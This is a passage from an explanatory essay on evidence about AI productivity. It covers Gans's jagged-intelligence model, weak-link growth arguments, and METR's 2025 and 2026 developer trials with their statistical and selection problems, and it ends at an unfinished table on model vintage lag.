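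The economist Joshua Gans built a mathematical version of this problem. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places tasks along a line and assumes that the model knows the right answer at scattered points. Between two known points it has to guess. If the gap between them has length L and a task lies at distance a from one end, the expected squared error is

a × (L − a) ÷ L

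This is zero at both ends of the gap, largest in the middle, and L ÷ 6 on average across the gap. A user who can't see where the gaps are should rely on the tool for everything only if the average error is tolerable.

That average is worse than the typical gap suggests, because a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge. If half of the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8, the average span is 5 meters. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the span at a randomly chosen point is on average 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters long.

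An AI with twice as many known points would have spans of 1 and 4 meters. Every error would be half as large, but the long gaps would still be four times as long as the short ones. In Gans's model, then, progress makes AI better everywhere but no more even. Gans offers this as a reason benchmark scores can keep rising while surprising failures continue. Eventually, though, even the worst errors become small enough to tolerate, and jaggedness matters little in practice.

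The bridge example shows that a benchmark would mislead if it gave every gap equal weight. One that sampled tasks in the same proportions as users would avoid this problem. In a later version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) focuses on the mismatch between a benchmark's mix of tasks and an organization's own. Suppose a model gets 95% of writing tasks and 55% of analysis tasks right, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. The model's score of 75% overstates its success rate at a firm whose work is 80% analysis (63%) and understates it at a firm whose work is 80% writing (87%). Gans recommends that developers publish scores for each type of task, so that firms can calculate an average for their own work.

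### How common such failures are

BCG designed the business case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, so it wasn't typical consulting work. The researchers tried several versions before settling on one. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that designing such a task wasn't easy because GPT-4 was surprisingly capable. The experiment is good evidence that tasks like this existed in 2023 and could mislead skilled professionals, but it provides almost no evidence of how much of a consultant's work such tasks made up.

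It was also only one task, a limitation Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge. They and BCG judged the two assignments comparably complex but graded them on different scales, so the results can't confirm that people found them equally hard. The plan the researchers registered before the experiment did not include the idea of a jagged frontier.

Part of the contrast between the two assignments may come from how easily graders could detect a mistake, since only the business case had a right answer. If they had judged the Kleding memos only on their writing, GPT-4 would have appeared to help with both assignments. And if some of the shoe proposals were commercially hopeless, the grades might not have reflected it.

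Other research gives the general pattern some support. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that working with AI tends to help people more with creating content than with making decisions. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of theory and evidence, found that a task's ambiguity mattered more than its complexity. AI helped most consistently with clearly structured tasks, even complex ones, while results on ambiguous tasks depended more on the user's skill and strategy. This suggests that the boundary is at least partly predictable.

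The 2026 article added new graders but no newer model, so it can't show whether current AI would still miss the clues in the interviews. The 19-point drop was measured using GPT-4 as it was in April 2023.

### From one weak step to a slow economy

Some economists think uneven ability will delay AI's economic effects. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI is good at some steps of a job and bad at others.
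2. A job's output is acceptable only if every step is done well.
3. The weakest step therefore limits how much AI can improve the job.
4. Most jobs contain at least one such step, so AI will change the economy slowly.

The second premise is plausible for many jobs. As Imas writes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a restaurant can't employ a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe. Economists call this an O-ring model, a name that goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. The quality of the output is the product of the quality of the steps:

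quality = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a job has ten steps and AI does each one correctly 99% of the time, the whole job comes out right about 90% of the time. If AI does one of those steps correctly only half the time, the figure falls to 46%, although the average score across the ten steps is still 94%. Perfecting the other nine steps would raise the success rate for the whole job only to 50%.

But this applies only if AI does the whole job. If a person takes over the weak step, quality recovers, and the limit becomes the time that person needs. Ignoring the time it takes to check AI's work,

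output per hour, compared with before = 1 ÷ share of the work that people still do

If people still do half of the work, output per hour doubles. If they do a tenth, it rises tenfold, and if they do a hundredth, a hundredfold. So the weakest step limits the gain, but the limit can be very high. *The Shape of AI*, from One Useful Thing, describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 systematic reviews of medical evidence in two days, work that would traditionally have taken about 12 years of labor. The gain was large even though the process still needed a person, because the AI couldn't email scientists to ask for unpublished data.

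The formula also implies that most of the benefit comes as a job nears full automation. Automating the first half of a job only doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% automation increases it tenfold. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the economist Charles Jones similarly argues that growth can't accelerate much until the vast majority of weak links are automated.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated how long this might take. In their model, even unlimited output from some tasks can't make up for a shortage of others. They set its parameters using the history of US automation and found that growth accelerates for at least 75 years, eventually reaching 5% a year or more. But output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. They call these numbers very preliminary, partly because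 they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly past tasks were automated. A forecast based on past automation will also underestimate growth if AI takes over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

Other models suggest that counting the tasks AI can do is a poor way to predict its effects. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), workers spend the time AI saves them on the steps that remain, and do those steps better. This can raise their pay, and it means measures of how much of a job AI can do will overstate how many workers it displaces.

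The order of the steps matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that AI tends to do steps that come one after another. If AI can do steps 1, 2 and 3 of a job, a person can hand over all three at once, whereas if it can do steps 1, 3 and 5, the person has to take over after each one. Letting AI do a middle step may make sense even when a person would do it better, because this avoids two handovers. Steady improvement in AI can therefore have little effect on a job for years, then a large one once AI can do the steps between those it could already do.

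### Whether the weak spots will last

The fourth step of the argument depends on weak spots persisting as AI improves, but some have disappeared. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave basic math as an example of something surprisingly hard for language models. By late 2025 Mollick was describing math as a former weakness, and within another year AI was solving famous open problems.

Mollick thinks AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, so progress comes in sudden jumps. AI could summarize a book well long before it could make attractive slides about it. When Google released a much better image generator in 2025, its tools could suddenly do both. But he expects jaggedness to persist, partly because language models can't learn permanently from new tasks, a weakness that had barely improved. The writer Tomas Pueyo disagrees, arguing that human ability is more or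 less fixed while AI's is growing quickly, so AI could remain uneven and still surpass people at everything.

Removing AI's weak spots could either lower or raise workers' pay. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) model an AI that is better than people at one kind of knowledge and worse at another. If people and AI can combine partial solutions, as a consultant could by adding evidence from the interviews to GPT-4's calculations, then improving AI's weak side lowers pay, because fewer problems need a person. If either the person or the AI has to solve the whole problem alone, the same improvement can raise pay, because AI stops bringing people problems that they couldn't have solved anyway. Ide and Talamàs say that existing studies of people working with AI typically don't show which case is closer to the truth.

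Weak links may slow AI's benefits without slowing its dangers. Jones points out that breaking a single link can do great damage, so an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system long before it could run a company.

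## The 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced developers

In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced developers down on ordinary tasks from their own to-do lists, whereas BCG's researchers had to search for a business case on which GPT-4 would mislead people.

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, such as the compiler for the programming language Haskell and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. On average the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and each developer had already made about 1,500 changes to the project. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each task went through the same steps:

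1. The developer described a real piece of work, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add, and split anything long into parts of two hours or less where possible.
2. The developer forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
4. With AI allowed, the developer could use any tool, or none. Otherwise all generative AI was off limits, including AI autocomplete.
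5. The developer submitted the code to the project as usual, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported the total working time. Most developers also recorded their screens.

Developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so they could not split the same work into more pieces when they had AI. This design avoids the main weakness of trials that count pull requests.

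METR gave most of the developers Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands. They used it mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in February and March 2025, when they did most of the work. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, averaging two hours each.

### Why the estimate is 19% and not 34%

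In a simple comparison of averages, the tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. Part of this difference arose because the AI group had, by chance, slightly harder tasks. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI and the others 106. A gap this large would arise by chance in more than a quarter of such trials, so it is no sign that anything went wrong.

Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

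log(time taken) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + d × log(forecast time without AI) + unexplained variation

The forecast is a proxy for difficulty, so b compares tasks that developers expected to take equally long. The percentage effect is e^b − 1, and a b of about 0.17 gives the 19% slowdown. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so adjusting for them can't remove any of AI's effect. The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise, because the forecasts predicted much of the variation in actual times.

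Difficulty explains only some of the drop from 34% to 19%. If the AI tasks were about 9% harder, adjusting for that reduces the slowdown to roughly 23% (1.34 ÷ 1.09). Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the regression's use of logarithms. Average minutes depend heavily on the longest tasks, while a regression on logs gives the same proportional change equal weight in short and long tasks. Suppose AI adds 10% to a half-hour task and 30% to a five-hour task. Total time rises by 28%, but averaging on a log scale gives an increase of about 20%.

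*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyzed METR's public data and estimated that AI increased total working time by 24% after adjusting for difficulty. Both this figure and METR's 19% are valid averages, but 24% is more useful to a manager who pays for hours, while 19% better describes a typical task. METR's confidence interval, from 2% to 39%, only just excludes zero, so the evidence for a slowdown is reasonably good but not overwhelming.

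An average slowdown also doesn't mean AI slowed every task. Developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken under the other condition. Lijo found that the data are compatible with AI helping on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

### Economists expected a large gain

While the trial was under way, METR asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The economists were mostly academics and PhD students from leading departments, and the machine-learning experts came from top AI companies and universities. METR gave them all a detailed description of the developers, projects and tools, and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate prediction.

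| Source of the estimate | Time with AI, for a task that takes 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes (95% confidence interval 102 to 139) |

The economists were as optimistic as the AI specialists, and both groups' forecasts were less accurate than the developers'. Economists and AI experts also gave similar forecasts of what AI would be able to do in a later survey by Karger and colleagues.

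Becker and colleagues don't report why the economists were so optimistic, but an economist who trusted the trials available at the time would have predicted a gain. Peng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues had both reported gains from Copilot. Economists who prefer experimental evidence can still be wrong if the experiments studied easier tasks or less experienced people.

The economists' forecast came from 34 people predicting the result of one trial, so it supports few further conclusions.

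### Why the developers felt faster

After doing the work, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. METR (2025) considered making this mistaken belief the headline finding instead of the slowdown, because the evidence for it was stronger and it seemed more likely to hold in other settings. Even the most favorable end of the confidence interval is a 2% slowdown, far from a 20% saving. METR decided to report the slowdown prominently too, partly because it was in tension with METR's own research on the length of tasks AI could do.

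The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had a reasonable idea of which tasks suited AI, though they expected too much from it overall. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown was greatest where they expected the least help.

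After the trial, the developers estimated AI's effect in a single exit-survey question about all their tasks together, so poor memory may have contributed to their error. Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, suggests that work with AI feels faster because it takes less mental effort and leaves time for other things. The trial offers some support for this. Some developers said that AI made the work easier, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. If AI does make programming less tiring, a developer might sensibly choose it even if the work takes somewhat longer.

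### What the screen recordings showed

To find out how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues labeled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity. After they removed recordings with technical faults, cheating or badly mismatched times, 74 tasks remained.

When allowed to use AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. But they also had to write instructions for the AI, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and every developer reported having to modify AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and did the job by hand.

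These percentages can't explain the 19% slowdown. Newman (2025) reports in *Not So Fast* that the labeled recordings leave out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns, partly because shorter videos were cheaper to label. The percentages are better evidence of the kinds of extra work AI creates than of how much time each kind takes.

### Five explanations with some support

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown in the first version of their paper and 21 in the revised version. They found support for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the rest.

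One of the five factors is overoptimism. Developers could ignore AI whenever it didn't help, so access to it should not have slowed down anyone who judged its usefulness accurately. But people who believe a tool saves them time will keep using it even when it doesn't.

Another explanation is that the developers knew their projects extremely well. AI slowed them more on tasks where they rated themselves highly experienced, and less on tasks where they needed to look things up. One developer who had never used a feature called Git hooks thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. But a developer who already knows how to fix a bug may take longer to explain the fix to an AI than to type it.

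The other three are that the AI was unreliable, struggled with large and complex projects, and lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. For example, it might delete a line that looked unnecessary but kept the software working with older versions. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the code to make a change.

Becker and colleagues call this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to test so many explanations well. Some explanations have better support than others. They could examine familiarity by comparing different tasks within the trial, but their evidence on project size came mostly from developers' comments and from the contrast with earlier trials, in which people wrote small programs from scratch.

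The six explanations they thought unlikely are mostly ways in which the trial could have gone wrong:

- Some developers switched to an unfamiliar editor when they used AI, but those who used similar editors for both kinds of task were still slowed down, by 24%.
- Developers might have misreported their hours, but the lengths of the screen recordings also gave a slowdown of about 25%.
- Developers might have broken the rules, but the researchers found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings.
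- Developers might have abandoned the harder tasks when they couldn't use AI. They left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it, and those who finished everything were slowed down by 21%.

The remaining two were that the result depended on the choice of statistical method, and that the developers used outdated models.

### How well the objections hold up

The most obvious objection to the trial is that it had only 16 developers. Each of them worked both with and without AI, so the slowdown can't simply reflect a comparison between fast people and slow ones. The small sample matters more when applying the result to other developers. METR's main confidence interval doesn't account for chance in who took part. When Becker and colleagues accounted for it by repeatedly resampling both the developers and their tasks, the interval became somewhat wider.

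The volunteers may also have been unrepresentative, because developers who rely heavily on AI might not want to give it up for half of their tasks. One participant said afterwards that this would probably keep them out of another trial. METR found that such reluctance had become a serious problem in its later trial.

A second objection is that the developers had too little practice with the tools. While 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before, only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them basic training and occasional tips. AI slowed those who already knew Cursor about as much as the others, and the slowdown didn't shrink over the first 50 hours of use.

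Hundreds of hours of practice with AI might help developers, but the trial provides little evidence that they would. Many critics pointed to the one developer who had reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience and was about 25% faster with AI. A second developer, whom AI had slowed down, later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had really used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Adding their tasks to the experienced group reduced its gain to roughly zero, and two people are too few to settle the question either way.

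A third objection is that the projects were unusual, and the critics are largely right about this. Goedecke points out that nearly all the named projects are libraries or compilers, which need very careful work because other programmers build on them. An AI model is much more likely to write acceptable code for a startup's prototype. Becker and colleagues agree that the result may not apply to small new projects or unfamiliar code, and say that large gains there would be consistent with their findings. In his talk, Becker said he believed AI had helped him on smaller projects.

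Other critics questioned whether the trial changed how people worked. Developers paid by the hour had less reason to hurry, but this applied to both kinds of task, so it would bias the result only if AI made it easier to dawdle. Becker saw no convincing sign of this in the recordings. Some developers may also have used AI too much because they knew they were in a study of it. According to Newman, people who said they used AI as they normally would did only 70 of the 246 tasks. AI slowed them less than it slowed the others, but it still didn't make them faster.

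Developers may also have been slower with AI because they did more thorough work. They wrote 47% more code per hour they had expected a task to take, but this difference could easily be chance, and more code isn't necessarily better code. Developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than those who said it hadn't, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

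Together, the objections give more reason to doubt that the result applies elsewhere than to doubt the result itself. AI probably slowed these developers down on these tasks, but it is much less clear how it affected other programmers, even at the time.

### Reconciling the trial with benchmarks

METR set out three possibilities: the trial understates what AI can do, benchmarks and anecdotes overstate it, or all of this evidence is compatible because it comes from different settings.

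The trial could understate AI's abilities because people don't necessarily get the best results a model can produce. Becker explained that METR puts a lot of effort and computing power into getting good benchmark results, while Cursor at the time may have gotten less out of the same models. Handing over part of a job can also be impractical. If AI can quickly do the first half of a task but can't do the second, a developer who needs to understand the first half to do the second may find it easier to do both. AI then saves no time, even though it can do half the task.

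METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested whether benchmarks overstate AI's abilities by giving 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects to an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked without human help. The tasks had taken the human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the projects' automated tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts by hand and judged none ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the automated tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most also had poor documentation or formatting.

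This supports the idea that automatic scoring overstates how useful the agent's work is, and METR later reached a similar conclusion with the projects' own maintainers as judges. But it doesn't fully explain the slowdown. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each of the 15 attempts. If that is right, a developer could have let the agent try first, repaired its work, and still finished about half an hour sooner than by starting from scratch, unless writing instructions and finding the faults used up the difference. METR describes the estimates as very rough, and the people who made them knew the projects less well than the developers did. Still, they suggest that poor code produces a slowdown only in combination with something else, such as wasted attempts or overoptimism.

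The trial also conflicts less with METR's time horizons than it seems to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour, measured by how long tasks take skilled newcomers. The trial's tasks averaged two hours for people who knew the code well, and would probably have taken newcomers longer. The benchmark therefore implied that the model would fail at most tasks of that length if it worked alone. Its 38% success rate on the shorter tasks was roughly what METR would have expected. The surprising result was that developers were slower when they had access to the model, even though they were free to ignore it.

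### How people cited the result

METR worried that people would overgeneralize from the trial. METR expected its main graph to circulate without the paper, so it put the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of tasks into the graph's title and subtitle. Becker and colleagues also listed six conclusions that the trial does not support:

- that AI fails to speed up many or most software developers
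- that it fails to speed up people in other kinds of work
- that it won't speed up these same developers in the near future
- that nobody could use the existing tools better
- that much more practice wouldn't help
- that none of these developers gained on any task

Some coverage was careful, such as the Reuters (2025) report that AI had slowed down experienced developers working on code they knew. Other headlines were broader. IT Brew's *AI coding tools might actually be slowing you down* (2025) extended the result to its readers. ITPro's *Think AI coding tools are speeding up work?* continued with the claim that they were "actually slowing developers down", though the article included METR's warning that the trial was a snapshot of one setting.

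People also used the trial in arguments about the whole economy. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* that the results contradicted promises such as a 15% boost to US GDP by 2035. A slowdown among 16 programmers in early 2025 is hardly evidence about GDP a decade later. Rogelberg connected the trial to the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that people have overestimated AI's productivity benefits, and quoted another economist, Anders Humlum, who took it as a reminder to be "very cautious about when to use these tools". Humlum's advice is much closer to what the trial found. Rogelberg also called the tools "brand new" to the developers, although nearly half of them had used Cursor before. Fortune first published the article in July 2025 and republished it the following January, when the models in the trial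 were no longer the best available.

Researchers have made mistakes too. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, wrongly states that METR's later trial left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged". METR estimated that the ten who returned took 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI in software development, fairly describes the 2025 trial as the closest to realistic conditions but limited by its 16 developers.

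## Why the follow-up trial gave no clean answer

In August 2025 METR began a second trial to find out whether newer AI tools had changed the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported its results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned that they were an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping.

The trial collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer ones. METR again assigned tasks at random. Many developers now used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. METR paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

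| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. The phrase sounds like a slowdown, and some articles have wrongly reported that the second trial found one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) makes the direction clear by describing the data as suggesting that recent models cause "material acceleration". *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake, in response to posts that presented the result as a clean 18% boost. The 18% figure comes from ten people, and its interval includes zero.

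The change between the trials is harder to dismiss as luck. A rough calculation that treats the estimates for the original 16 and the returning ten as independent suggests that the relative time taken with AI fell by 31%, with an interval from 5% to 50%. But effects can also vary between groups of people. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if AI's effect varied as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, repeats of the first trial could find anything from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, even if AI had not improved.

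### Missing developers and tasks

METR's main concern was that some developers and tasks never entered the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

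Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, and the developer submits only the 70. The trial correctly measures a saving of 5% on the tasks it includes, but the saving on all the developer's work is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%

Recruiting thousands more developers who withhold tasks in the same way would only make the 5% estimate more precise. The trial would measure 5% whether AI saved no time on the withheld tasks, making the true average 3.5%, or saved 90%, making it 30.5%.

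METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back tasks, and nobody knows what share of their tasks they held back. If 40% of developers each held back a quarter of their tasks, only 10% of tasks would be missing, and the true average in the example would be 10.5%. METR thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. But the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, and they may matter most for judging what the newest tools can do.

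METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on AI's benefit. That seems likely, but the conclusion assumes developers knew which tasks AI would speed up. In the first trial they judged this fairly well but overestimated the overall speedup, so a developer's refusal to work without AI is weak evidence that it would have saved them time.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's public data to explore how large the bias might be. The average time saving was 6% overall. It was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favorable cases in the data, which raised the estimated saving to 20%.

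TFD chose assumptions that favored large gains and did not offer 20% as a best guess. The 20% isn't an upper limit either, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the sample. If one of them went from 20 hours to two, for example, the saving would be 90%.

The lower pay probably made selection worse too. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but it cut the pay while the tools were improving, so it can't separate the two effects using the trial data.

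### Unfinished tasks and overlapping work

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. In one respect this is more serious than withholding tasks, because it happens after random assignment and so makes the comparison itself unfair.

A developer might have two tasks that both look like two-hour jobs. Without AI, one takes 2 hours and the other turns out to need 6, so the developer gives up on it. With AI, the tasks take 1.5 and 3 hours, and the developer finishes both. If many developers do this, the average recorded time is 2 hours without AI and 2.25 hours with it. AI seems to slow people down by about 12%, though it would cut the total time for both tasks by 44%. METR adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take, but that would not help here because they expected both tasks to take equally long.

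Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. A developer might spend 10 minutes writing instructions, work on something else for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then review its work for another 10. If the job would have taken 50 minutes by hand, AI has either added 20% to the time or cut it by 60%, depending on whether the developer reports the full hour or only the 20 minutes of attention. Unlike the other problems, this one could bias the result in either direction.

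Some developers also said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they had AI. METR judged all of these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

People who are used to AI may also have become slower without it. *Cyborg evals* gives the example of a task that took eight hours in 2024 and now takes an engineer 20 hours without AI. If the same task takes six hours with AI, a trial today would find a saving of 70%, but the saving compared with 2024 is only 25%. The 70% is what a company would lose if its AI tools stopped working tomorrow, while the 25% is what it has gained since it started using them. If this loss of skill is common, METR's estimates may not be a lower bound on that gain.

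### Asking workers instead

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal because respondents don't have to give up AI. The 349 people in METR's survey of February to April 2026 included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. Their median reported gain was 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value. METR measured value with three questions, including how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them.

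On one of the value questions, respondents also estimated how much AI had helped them a year earlier and would help them a year later. The medians were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. If people exaggerated all three by the same proportion, the growth between those dates would still be right. But they gave all three answers at once, so the trend may reflect a general belief that AI is improving. The March 2025 figure is another reason for doubt, because the first trial measured a slowdown at that time, though in a different group of people.

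There are other reasons to distrust the answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Two of the value questions should have given matching answers but did not. METR also looked into the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

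METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they were more realistic because they knew about the first trial. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the kind of work they do.

### Why speed and value differ

When AI makes some tasks easier, people do more of them. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows how this produces three different answers to how much AI helps.

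In its example, an engineer works an eight-hour day and at first writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each type of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

- The **old tasks** took 8 hours and would now take 6, so the gain in speed is 8 ÷ 6, or 33%.
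- The **new tasks** take 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so the gain is 12 ÷ 8, or 50%.
- The gain in **value** depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. If value is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The answers spread further apart when the improvement is bigger. If a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one hour now, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 200% on new tasks and 124% in value. So when someone reports being three times as fast, it matters a great deal which tasks they mean.

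METR shows that the gain in value always lies between the other two if people choose their tasks to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each. The first trial gives good reason to doubt that they know this. Someone who wrongly believes AI is excellent at a task may do more of it and produce less value than before.

The distortion can be large even when AI affects little of a person's week. METR imagines an academic who spends 10% of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The calculated speedup is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, though the website may be worth very little. METR calls something a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick. Because such tasks can easily inflate the speedup, METR was surprised that its respondents' answers on speed and value were not further apart.

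Randomized trials have this problem too. Developers in METR's trials chose tasks knowing they might or might not have AI, so their tasks were probably a mixture of what they would have done before AI and what they would do with it. The results therefore don't exactly match any of the three measures.

### Whether trials get worse as AI gets better

Statistical power is a trial's chance of detecting a real effect. Better AI should increase it, because large effects are easier to detect than small ones. If AI cut the time for every task by 80%, even a trial with 16 developers would probably detect the effect.

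The selection of people and tasks gets worse as AI improves. The more AI helps with a task, the less willing a developer is to risk having to do it without AI. In an extreme case, developers would submit only the tasks that AI barely helps with, and trial after trial would find a saving of about 5% while the true saving rose from 10% to 50%. An economist who followed only the trials would conclude that AI progress had stopped.

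Trials also become more expensive. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without it costs $100 in the AI group and $1,000 in the control group. But these problems come from asking volunteers to give up a useful tool for work they care about, and researchers can change both the terms and the work.

### Possible repairs

METR proposed several alternatives in February 2026. It could run shorter, more intensive trials and pay more, which would make developers more likely to accept working without AI for a few days. This is the most direct remedy, but it would show little about gains that take months of practice to appear. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then have less opportunity to hold back particular tasks, but those who rely on AI would be even less likely to volunteer. The estimate would also be less precise because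 it would compare different people rather than tasks done by the same person.

Researchers can prevent people from withholding tasks by giving everyone the same ones, but this is less realistic because people would no longer be working on projects they know well. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes dropping the no-AI group. Researchers would estimate how long each of 50 tasks would take an unaided person, then time people doing them with the latest AI. Testing each new model would cost about $10,000. Nobody would have to give up AI, but any error in the estimates would carry over into the result. If a task estimated at 80 hours really takes 40, the measured gain would be twice the true one.

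As of early December 2026, METR's list of research included no later trial comparing developers with and without AI. METR had, however, tried out a fixed task in which everyone used AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model additional training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

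This design largely solves the problem of refusal and directly measures progress between models. But it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a single task with an easily measured result is open to many of the same objections as a benchmark.

Studies of company records don't depend on volunteers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, assuming each line of code was as good and as concise as before. That is a big assumption, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

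METR has also looked at whether research as a whole is speeding up, which matters more for forecasting AI than how much faster any one person works. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data on models, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

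## How the age of the models affects field evidence

METR's fixed-task study compared two models directly. Most field studies test only one, and people keep citing them long after better models have come out. Model vintage lag is the time between the release of the model in a study and the moment someone uses the study as evidence:

vintage lag = time from release to data collection + time from data collection to publication + time from publication to citation

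The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast of how much AI will raise US productivity over the next ten years rested partly on evidence about a model that was already about four years old. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) attributes his assumption that AI raises productivity by an average of 27% on the tasks it affects to early studies of customer support and writing. The customer-support tool used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The four years include the months before the company in the study began using it, the time until Brynjolfsson and colleagues finished their first draft in April 2023, and the further year before Acemoglu published his forecast.

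### Three studies and their dates

| Study | Model tested | Data collected | First published | A leading model then | Journal publication | A leading model then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
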